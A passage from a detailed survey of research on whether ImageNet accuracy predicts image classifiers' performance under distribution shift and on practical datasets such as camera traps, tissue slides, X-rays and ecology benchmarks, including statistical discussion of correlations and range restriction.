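In the example above, β(90%) is 68%, so a model that scores 90% on the original images and 73% on the shifted ones has an effective robustness of 5 points. A model can gain effective robustness while getting worse on both test sets, as long as it loses less accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from adding a method to a given model.

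"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It used 78 standard networks to fit a line relating accuracy on the original ImageNet test set to accuracy on shifted images, then compared 86 networks whose training or design aimed at robustness with that line. On photographs and video frames collected separately from ImageNet, including the test set ObjectNet, the robustness methods brought little or no improvement over the line.

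Networks trained on more varied data were the main exception to the linear trend between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Quantity alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the line.

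Miller and colleagues later found larger gains for two CLIP models, which were trained on 400 million captioned web images and given only descriptions of the ImageNet classes. These models scored only about 60% on ImageNet but were clearly above the line on every natural ImageNet shift in the study, so a ranking by ImageNet accuracy would undervalue them. Further training can remove such an advantage. ImageNet networks applied directly to CIFAR-10 were above the CIFAR-10 line but fell back onto it after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 images.

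Because new photographs are expensive to collect and label, researchers often alter existing ones, for example by adding blur, noise or simulated snow. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to such corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Networks trained to resist these attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

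The result depends on the shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, combining two methods that alter the training images put a network 11.2 points above the line. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested networks on disturbances that gradually grow stronger. Larger networks lost less accuracy, but within one family of vision transformers, their higher original accuracy explained the whole benefit. After correcting for original accuracy, size correlated negatively with shifted accuracy (−0.36).

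### Why the models line up

In an early illustration, Recht and colleagues supposed that every test set mixes easy and hard images and that only the proportions change. Accuracy on the new test set is then a linear function of accuracy on the old one. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive a linear relationship from a testable assumption about real models, that better ones correctly classify nearly every image that weaker ones do.

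Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. All three are right on 60% of the images, only the top two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. A shift changes how common these groups are. If the two 10% groups grow or shrink by the same factor, a plot of the models' new scores against their old ones is exactly a straight line. If the shift can change the groups without limit, the scores can fall far from a line. For example, the three models could score 50%, 90% and 90% on the new images.

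Mania and Sra used triples of real models to measure the change between ImageNet and the rebuilt test set. Groups like these shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, apart from a small allowance for very rare groups. Each group that made up 10% of the original images would then make up between 6.9% and 13.8% of the new ones. The middle model could be at most about 3.5 points off the line through the other two, or 5.5 points with the allowance.

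This pattern depends on the models' correct answers being nested, meaning that a stronger model gets right every image a weaker one does. If the three models made their mistakes independently, a shift of the same size could give them accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model would then be in last place, 16 points below the line. Real ImageNet models are close to nested. Among 66 of them, the weaker model in every pair was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images, and in about three quarters of pairs this happened on less than 5%.

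Miller and colleagues have a different model, which explains the probit scale and also predicts a failure. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with *d* dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained before the shift,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy})$$

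with an error that shrinks as 1/√*d*. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the random movement hardly affects its accuracy.

The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes their shape in CIFAR-10 because it adds equal variation in every direction, while real images vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, *R²* rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

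### The tissue samples

The worst fit in the table is for Camelyon17, a set of small image patches from lymph nodes of breast cancer patients. The task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The two answers are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The training patches come from three hospitals and the shifted test patches from another, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with about 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' patches scored from 50% to 95% on the new hospital's.

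Random variation between training runs does not explain this, because *R²* was still 0.39 after Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten runs. It rose to 0.77 when they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on held-out patches from the original hospitals was highest.

The test set may contribute too. Its 85,054 patches would normally make the sampling error tiny, but they come from only ten slides. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so they are far from independent. Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling a test set of 10,000 aeroplane and cat images with altered copies of a few pictures. The *R²* was 0.66 with few source pictures and 0.94 with many.

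The way researchers split the original data can also destroy the relation between scores on original and shifted images. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset randomly divided photographs from the same cameras between the training and test sets. The cameras shoot in bursts, so near-identical photographs ended up in both sets. Many pretrained models scored similarly high on this test set but very differently on photographs from new cameras. A later version split the photographs by date, and the relation became much clearer.

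### When the higher score goes with lower shifted accuracy

A misleading benchmark score is more harmful than an uninformative one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of training photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. A model could learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means.

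Suppose that identifying an animal by its shape gives the right answer on 80% of both the original and the shifted photographs, while identifying it by the background gives the right answer on 95% of the original photographs and 30% of the shifted ones. The table shows how accuracy changes as a model relies on the background for more of the images.

| Share of images judged by background | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
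|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 87.5% | 55% |
| All | 95% | 30% |

Each point gained on the original test set loses more than three points on the shifted one. If the background still indicated the correct label in 85% of the shifted photographs, relying on it would raise both scores. The ranking reverses only when the background becomes less reliable than the alternative cue.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals in Camelyon17. They took ten published networks that differed only in their random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on the original hospitals were less accurate at the new one. Because the versions differed little in accuracy on the original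 hospitals, the team also trained sets of 24 classifiers, with a penalty for relying on the same features as others in the set. Across this wider range, as accuracy on the original hospitals increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed these downward trends, which disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes. The points then formed a vertical line. They found inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird.

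Most of these comparisons are between versions of the same model, so they do not contradict the finding that ResNet usually beats AlexNet on new photographs too. But developers choose between versions when they decide how long to train or which settings to keep, usually by accuracy on the original data. On the datasets with an inverse relation, developers who choose this way discard the versions that would do best on the shifted images.

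Wrong training labels can turn the positive relation between accuracy on original and shifted images into a negative one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, used satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious cue for the label. They trained more than 400 networks, some on clean labels and some on labels corrupted with probability 0.5. With clean labels, original and shifted accuracy rose together. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher original accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. Networks whose training stopped before they fitted all the noisy labels still showed a positive but weaker relation.

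A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising something about the image that has nothing to do with the true class. On the original distribution these irrelevant features may do little harm, but a shift can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Let *m* be the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, with weights between τ and *M* in size, and let *C* be the highest score it gives to any image it places in a class. Let γ measure how consistently the shift pushes against those weights, and σ how much the shift varies. If *C* is at most τγ*m*, the shift changes the answer for an image in that class with a probability of at least

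$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With τ, *M* and σ all equal to 1, γ = 0.5 and *C* = 5, this is 46% for 20 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100. In the simulations, when labels were noisy, adding training data raised accuracy on the original distribution, but it also increased the number of wrong labels to memorise, and accuracy on the shifted distribution fell.

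The satellite experiment used a very high rate of label noise. In a simpler experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the relation was positive at low noise levels and became negative at higher ones.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Spurious cues may rarely do much damage in practice, which would explain why so many results fall on straight lines even though such cues can reverse a ranking. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the lines instead result from flaws in the benchmarks. Domain generalization is the study of models that must work on data from a source they weren't trained on, and many of its benchmarks are meant to test whether models avoid spurious cues.

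Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such a cue, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that one condition is for the link between cue and label to reverse or become much weaker after the shift. In the photographs of cows and camels, a background that is right 30% of the time would meet this condition, but 85% would be too high. Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed the line. They conclude that these benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that a high score is not evidence that a model does not rely on spurious cues. To build better benchmarks, they suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change the link between cue and label.

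This criticism concerns what the benchmarks were built to test. If a park ranger's new cameras differ from the old ones in the same way as those in the wildlife dataset, the ranger can still use the line to choose a model. But the line doesn't show that the same model will be best after a different kind of change, such as a species moving into a habitat where it had rarely been photographed.

Because each shifted score is an average, the line can slope upward even when better models do worse on some of the shifted images. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on four fifths of the shifted images and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises, from 76% to 80%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of images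 on which this upward trend did not hold. Such a search could find some groups by chance, but the images within the groups had recognisable content in common, which is stronger evidence because chance alone would not produce it.

### Underspecification

Models with the same held-out accuracy can perform very differently on shifted images, as the tissue samples show. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Stress tests reveal these differences by checking a particular requirement, such as whether a model still works on tissue stained at another hospital.

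The ten Camelyon17 networks that Teney and colleagues retrained had the same design and training data, and their accuracy on images from the original hospitals was similar. Their accuracy at the new hospital varied with the random numbers used to start training. A larger test set from the original hospitals would measure accuracy there more precisely, but it would not show which network to use at the new hospital.

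*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for studying changes in the link between a data source and the label, reports a similar result for accuracy on the worst-performing group. Across five runs with different random starts, this accuracy on the original distribution did not reliably predict its value after the shift, though five runs are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The accuracy after the shift varied closely with the size of the shift.

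Pathologists know that the exact colour of a stain does not determine whether tissue is cancerous, and researchers can use this knowledge by randomly varying the colours during training. When Miller and colleagues did so on Camelyon17, average accuracy at the new hospital rose considerably, and the *R²* between accuracy on the original hospitals and accuracy at the new one increased from 0.40 to 0.77. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten runs raised *R²* to 0.95. All of these models were fairly accurate on the original hospitals, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same line.

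## ImageNet progress on practical and ecological datasets

Many users of image classifiers, such as a park service with 14,000 sorted wildlife photographs, have labelled pictures of their own. They can download a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, but they need to know which network to choose. Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly predicted the average result of fine-tuning on 12 datasets, but all 12 contained pictures from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) later tested other kinds of images by fine-tuning 19 networks on six datasets that people had collected to solve practical problems.

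### Six datasets from outside the web

Fang and colleagues looked for datasets with images from varied sources other than web searches, tasks that experts had designed for an application, and strong existing results to compare against. Four of the datasets come from popular Kaggle competitions, whose leaderboards supplied those results. Each competition was funded by an organisation with an interest in solving the problem. The camera-trap and satellite datasets widened the range of applications.

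| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training images | Evaluation images | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal | 15 | 14,071 | 15,215 | Accuracy |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | 5 | 2,930 | 732 | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify and locate proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 5,664 | Macro F1 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma, a skin cancer | 2 | 46,372 | 11,592 | Area under the ROC curve |
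| Cassava Leaf Disease | Tell healthy leaves from four diseases | 5 | 17,118 | 4,279 | Accuracy |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 5,400 | Accuracy |

Accuracy suits only some of these tasks. In the skin dataset, 8.8% of the images show melanoma, so a model that labeled every lesion harmless would be 91.2% accurate. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a model gives a random melanoma a higher risk score than a random harmless lesion. For a single class, the F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages this score over all classes, so a rare protein counts as much as a common one.

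The eye disease grades run from 0 to 4, and confusing 0 with 4 is worse than confusing 0 with 1. Let *O*ᵢⱼ be the number of images with true grade *i* and predicted grade *j*, and let *E*ᵢⱼ be the number expected if the predictions had no relation to the truth. The quadratic weighted kappa is then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

It is 1 for perfect grading and 0 for chance, and an error of four grades counts 16 times as much as an error of one.

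The networks ranged from AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, to EfficientNet B4, with 83.4%, and included three vision transformers. Because a poorly tuned network can score lower than it should, Fang and colleagues tried 60 combinations of training settings for each network on each dataset and reported the best result. This probably inflated the scores a little, but every network had the same advantage.

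The evaluation images came from the same field data as the training images. Most splits were random, and the camera-trap images came from cameras that were also in the training set, although the dataset has a separate test for new locations. The study therefore tests whether progress on one task carries over to another, not how well a classifier would work once deployed.

### Small gains above 70%

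Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the practical tasks. Much of that trend came from five old or very small networks that scored below 70% on ImageNet. For the other 14, Fang and colleagues report the correlations and slopes in the middle columns below, with every metric on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the slope of a line fitted to their published scores for all 19.

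| Dataset | Correlation above 70% | Slope above 70% | Slope for all 19 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Protein atlas | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

A slope of 0.11 means that models scoring ten points higher on ImageNet scored, on average, about one point higher on the camera trap dataset. On the cassava leaf dataset, they scored only about 0.2 points higher.

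The two largest slopes depend heavily on a few networks. Without ConvNeXt-tiny, which was clearly the best on the camera-trap images at 78.5%, the slope for that dataset would be about zero. On the protein images, the three vision transformers scored 58 to 61, while the 11 other networks above 70% on ImageNet scored 67 to 70. Leaving out the transformers reduces that slope from 0.29 to 0.12.

EfficientNet B4, the best of the 19 networks on ImageNet, came ninth on the camera-trap dataset. VGG-16, a 2014 design that scored ten points lower on ImageNet, came second. Another VGG network came first on the cassava-leaf dataset, though it beat ConvNeXt-tiny by only about four images out of 4,279. But ConvNeXt-tiny, which was third on ImageNet, came first or second on five of the six datasets, so a user who tried the top three ImageNet networks would usually have found a very good one.

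Fang and colleagues ranked the 19 networks on each of the six practical datasets and compared each ranking with two predictors, ImageNet accuracy and average performance on the other five datasets. The average was the better predictor on three of the six. On the camera traps, Spearman's coefficient was 0.58 for ImageNet and 0.93 for the average. On eye disease it was 0.30 and 0.70, and on cassava leaves 0.52 and 0.74. The two predictors were about equally good on proteins and melanoma, and ImageNet was slightly better on the satellite images. The six tasks have little in common visually, so some networks seem to be better suited to fine-tuning in ways that ImageNet accuracy does not capture.

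Fang and colleagues also found a stronger link with ImageNet when they scored the melanoma models by accuracy rather than by the area under the curve.

### Was there room to improve?

A trend can be flat because scores are already near the maximum, not because progress has failed to carry over. A mediocre ImageNet network can reach 99% on the MNIST digits, which leaves a better one little room to improve. The satellite images are nearly as easy, since every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5% on them.

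The competition results help rule out such a ceiling elsewhere. The winning entry in the eye disease competition reached a kappa of 0.936 on Kaggle's private test data. It combined several models and used techniques such as stronger data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) and using 88,702 extra images from an earlier competition.

Fang and colleagues then added larger input images, stronger augmentation and the extra data to three of their own networks. ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both scored 0.896 on the private test data, and ResNet-152 scored 0.890, although ResNet-50 has the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the three. With the other conditions fixed, stronger augmentation raised ResNet-50 from about 0.87 to 0.90. A single Inception-ResNet v2 from the winning entry reached 0.927, 0.03 higher than Fang and colleagues' network with the same architecture. That gap is larger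 than the spread among the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet, which differed by less than 0.02 on the researchers' own split.

So performance could have improved, but better ImageNet networks did not improve it. The comparison with the winners is weaker evidence that improvement was possible with only 2,930 training images, because the winners had about 30 times as many. The augmentation result is stronger evidence, since the training data stayed the same.

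These experiments also show that kappa on one data split poorly predicts kappa on another. The original networks scored about 0.92 on images that Fang and colleagues had held out from the competition's training data. On the private test data, the same networks scored at least 0.03 below the improved versions, so their kappa was roughly 0.87 or less.

On the protein images, too, competitors improved on the fine-tuned networks by using outside data, removing bad examples and combining models. The winner used a single DenseNet-121, a design from 2016. In the cassava competition, the winner's EfficientNet B4 scored 89.5%, its MobileNet 89.4% and its vision transformer 88.8%. The combined system scored 91.3%.

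### Web pictures and field pictures

Fang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from Kornblith and colleagues' because of where the images come from. They argue that anyone can do well on web images by training a very large model on many of them. Images from microscopes and automatic cameras may not resemble anything in that training data.

Fang and colleagues checked other explanations. Their datasets have few classes, but when they ran the same procedure on CIFAR-10, which has only ten, ImageNet accuracy predicted the results well. The training sets were of similar size in both studies, and a network's size did not predict its results either. They acknowledge that the findings may not extend to larger datasets or other kinds of sensor, because all six datasets had fewer than 50,000 training images and used ordinary colour channels.

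The Fréchet inception distance, which measures visual difference by comparing the statistics of a network's features on two sets of images, only partly supports the explanation. The practical datasets are 152 to 231 units from ImageNet, and the 12 web datasets are 40 to 183 units away. But the aircraft photographs, which come from the web, are further from ImageNet than the camera-trap, cassava-leaf and satellite images.

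The results for CLIP also complicate the argument. The largest CLIP model that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned was trained on web images and scored 85.4% on ImageNet, more than any of the 19 networks. It beat all of them on all six practical datasets, by almost five points on the camera traps but only a quarter of a point on the cassava leaves. The model was large and took larger images as input, so its training data can't explain all of the gains. In comparisons between networks of the same design, CLIP's training data helped on camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves but not consistently on the other three datasets.

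### Five hundred architectures

Most of the 19 networks had become well known partly because they did well on ImageNet. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) avoided this selection in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* by generating 500 architectures at random. All were convolutional networks, which scan images with small learned filters, and needed about the same amount of computation per image. The team trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, then compared how the architectures ranked on each dataset.

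The third column below uses a smaller version of ImageNet with roughly as many classes as the other dataset.

| Dataset | Spearman's ρ with ImageNet | Spearman's ρ with reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Insects (museum specimens, 291 species) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
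| Natural scenes | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | −0.44 | 0.29 |

Nearly every network had an error rate below half a percent on the concrete images, so the networks could hardly be ranked. On the natural scenes and power lines, choosing a design by its ImageNet score would have been worse than choosing at random.

Museum insects gave the highest correlation, while CIFAR-10, which came from the web, gave a slightly negative one, so this pattern doesn't follow the division between web and field images. The number of classes seems to matter more. Reducing ImageNet to the matching number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. Keeping all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each helped much less, so having less data was not the main reason for the rise.

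Part of the difference came from depth, since adding layers tended to raise the error on the natural scenes, power lines and CIFAR-100. Deeper networks also had higher errors on the training images, which means they were failing to learn the data rather than memorising it. Training was simple and brief, with only ten passes through ImageNet. When Tuggener and colleagues trained all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 for over six times as long, the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly further, so the short schedule does not seem to explain the difference.

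These results come from networks trained from scratch, which is the main reason they don't contradict those of Kornblith and colleagues, who also found weak correlations when training from scratch on small datasets. When Tuggener and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead, the correlation rose most on the datasets where pretraining improved accuracy most, including the natural scenes. On the power lines, error rates became so small that no strong correlation was possible. The negative correlations therefore matter less to a park service that fine-tunes a downloaded network than to a laboratory designing a new architecture.

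### Sixteen networks on chest X-rays

In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They trained 16 well-known architectures both from scratch and from ImageNet weights, and averaged each model's area under the ROC curve over five conditions and a "no finding" category. The Spearman correlation between this average and ImageNet accuracy was 0.08 for models trained from scratch and 0.06 for models trained from ImageNet weights.

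The second figure is weak evidence. With ImageNet weights, all 16 networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, and the 95% interval for a single network was about 0.026 wide, twice the gap between best and worst. The test set can barely distinguish these networks, so no benchmark could predict their order. Networks trained from scratch ranged from 0.814 to 0.866, and the difference between the extremes was well outside the margin of error, so their coefficient of 0.08 is more informative. Even so, with 16 networks the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.55.

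Ke and colleagues noticed that EfficientNet, MobileNet and MNASNet, whose designs came partly from automated searches for high ImageNet scores, did worse on the X-rays than the older ResNet and DenseNet. They suggest that the searches had overfitted to ImageNet. Size may also explain the difference, because larger networks did better when trained from scratch (ρ = 0.79), and the searched networks are mostly small, having been designed to reach high ImageNet accuracy with few parameters. When the networks started from ImageNet weights, one of the EfficientNets had the highest score of all.

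Starting from ImageNet weights raised the average score by about 0.015, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst pretrained networks. Pretraining on ImageNet therefore mattered more for X-rays than the choice among these 16 designs.

### Forty-six models on ecology tasks

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) made a broader comparison with newer models. It tested the frozen features of 46 published models on nine public ecology tasks, with 3.1 million images in total. The tasks include naming plants from pressed specimens, recognising individual beluga whales, sorting plankton under a microscope and describing what zebras and giraffes are doing in drone videos. The main metric was again macro F1, because many of the species are rare.

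ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average BioBench score (95% interval 20% to 58%). The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.55 (interval 0.45 to 0.64). Among models with ImageNet accuracy above 75%, it was 0.42 (interval 0.15 to 0.65).

*BioBench* reports these figures inconsistently. In another passage, the coefficient falls from 0.82 to 0.55 above the 75% threshold, and in the introduction it falls to below 0.25 on three of the tasks. The first pair of values, 0.55 and 0.42, is the safest to use because it comes with intervals and significance tests.

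Stevens also turns these coefficients into a practical risk, the chance that the better of two models on ImageNet is the worse one on BioBench. The formula is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

which gives about 22% for all models and 30% for those above 75%. The formula is exact for Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of models, but not for Spearman's ρ. In the earlier example with four models, one of the six pairs changed order, which is 17%. Kendall's τ was 0.67, and half of 1 − 0.67 is indeed 17%, while Spearman's ρ of 0.8 would give only 10%.

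If the two sets of scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, we can convert one coefficient to the other:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

A ρ of 0.55 then corresponds to a τ of 0.38, and a ρ of 0.42 to a τ of 0.29. The chances of picking the worse model are about 31% and 36%, which are higher than Stevens reports but lower than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

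ImageNet and BioBench rankings agree more closely when only the best model from each of the 11 families is compared. SigLIP 2, trained on web images with text, came first on both benchmarks, and its predecessor SigLIP came second on both. Spearman's coefficient for these 11 models is 0.92, which is high partly because their ImageNet scores vary widely, from 34% to 89%.

The average hides large differences between tasks. BioCLIP 2, a species-recognition model, is nine points behind SigLIP 2 on ImageNet. It leads by eight points on pressed plants and by 12 on fungi, but trails by more than 27 on mammal behaviour in web videos. On plankton, none of the 11 models scored above 4.2%, so there was almost no difference between models for ImageNet scores to predict.

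Some of the disagreement with ImageNet may come from the test procedure. Kornblith and colleagues also found a weak correlation when they used frozen features from developers' published models, but it strengthened when they fine-tuned the networks. *BioBench* has no fine-tuned results. Its 46 models also differ in training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

### How a narrow range weakens a correlation

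Fang et al. and Stevens both report weaker correlations after removing models with low ImageNet scores. Some weakening is inevitable. Suppose that scores on a practical task rise linearly with ImageNet accuracy, with some random scatter, and that the correlation is 0.9. The linear trend then accounts for 81% of the variance and the scatter for 19%. If we keep only models whose ImageNet scores have a quarter of the original standard deviation, the variance due to the trend shrinks by a factor of 16, to about 5% of the original total, while the scatter remains at 19%. The correlation falls to the square root of 5/24, or about 0.46, even though each extra point on ImageNet still predicts the same average gain on the practical task.

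This effect is called range restriction. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new standard deviation of the ImageNet scores divided by the old one, the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Across all 19 networks in Fang and colleagues' study, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on the camera-trap dataset and 0.82 with performance on the protein dataset. Excluding networks below 70% ImageNet accuracy lowered these correlations to 0.17 and 0.26. It also cut the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy from 8.1 to 3.9 points, but this narrower range alone would have lowered the correlations only to about 0.52 and 0.56.

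The slopes are more informative because range restriction does not change them on average. They fell by more than half on all six datasets, which suggests that gains really did level off. Fourteen networks are too few to establish this for the camera traps, where the slope of 0.11 has a 95% margin of about 0.40 either way, which includes the original 0.39. The margins are much narrower for eye disease, melanoma, cassava leaves and satellite images. Even at the top of those margins, ten more points on ImageNet would bring at most about 1.5 points on any of these four datasets, which supports the finding that their gains were small.

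The drop in *BioBench* from 0.55 to 0.42 is much less convincing. The two intervals overlap heavily, and if the 75% threshold halved the spread of ImageNet scores, range restriction alone would lower the coefficient to about 0.31. There may be no sudden loss of predictive power at 75%. Range restriction doesn't affect the coefficient of 0.55 for all 46 models, because their scores cover a wide range. It also doesn't explain Tuggener and colleagues' negative correlations, since narrowing the range of a positive linear relation weakens it but does not reverse it.

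The low correlations still matter to someone choosing a model. A park service today would choose among networks with high ImageNet scores, and within that group the scores are a poor guide to which will work best, even if range restriction is the reason. Range restriction undermines only the further claim that ImageNet progress has stopped being useful for real-world tasks.

### General multimodal models in 2026

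Many people now ask general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini questions about pictures, without training a model themselves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple, everyday tasks, some in text and some with images, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly in repeated attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

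Images from laboratory work are much harder for such models. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) collected 161 tasks from 31 contributors with professional experience in the life sciences. Typical tasks include comparing bands on a gel, measuring a feature on a map of circular DNA, and setting a boundary between two groups of cells on a plot. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 26.5% correctly. For each model, between 83% and 93% of errors came from misreading the image, most often from miscounting, and few came from applying a wrong scientific principle.

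Models struggle with some non-scientific images as well as scientific ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles that need no expertise, such as counting separate shapes or regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The laboratory tasks are demanding in other ways too, since independent experts took an average of 16 minutes to answer one and justify the answer.

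The gap between 97% and 26.5% is also no evidence about rankings, because a model can score 70 points lower on one test than on another and still be the best on both. Testing whether everyday accuracy predicts laboratory accuracy would require running the same models on both benchmarks and comparing their rankings. The published results don't allow this comparison for the top model on Humanity's First Exam. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led that benchmark, but Lau and colleagues did not test it.

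Even on the same 161 laboratory tasks, the ranking depended on whether the models could use tools. Lau and colleagues let seven of the models write and run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, all within the same software. Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to 65.8% and took first place, and Kimi K3 rose from 20.9% to 64.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tied for first without tools, reached 40.4% and came fifth. The Spearman correlation between the rankings with and without tools is about 0.37.

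## Test sets built to resemble deployment

Researchers can build a test set that imitates the conditions in which people will use a model, but they usually don't. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. It found that test data normally came from the same distribution as the training data and was often old.

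Three groups have tried to test models under conditions closer to real use. One told photographers how to pose each object, another tested models on images from cameras and hospitals left out of training, and the third compared results on household photographs from dozens of countries.

### Household objects posed by instruction

Photographs of chairs posted online usually show the chair upright in a typical room. A network trained on such photographs can use the pose and the room as clues. To remove these clues, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) told Mechanical Turk workers how to take the pictures for *ObjectNet*. Workers picked an object they had at home, and software randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 orientations, and a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The workers carried the object into the room, turned it to match a box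 shown on their phone, and photographed it from the chosen viewpoint.

The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 classes. Nearly a quarter of all the photographs taken were pictures of a screen, from workers who didn't have the object.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on the 113 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet also contains. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet, whether they counted only the first guess or any of the top five. ResNet-152 scored 29%. In a preliminary check, seven people were right about 95% of the time. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their scores on the two datasets showed no sign of narrowing.

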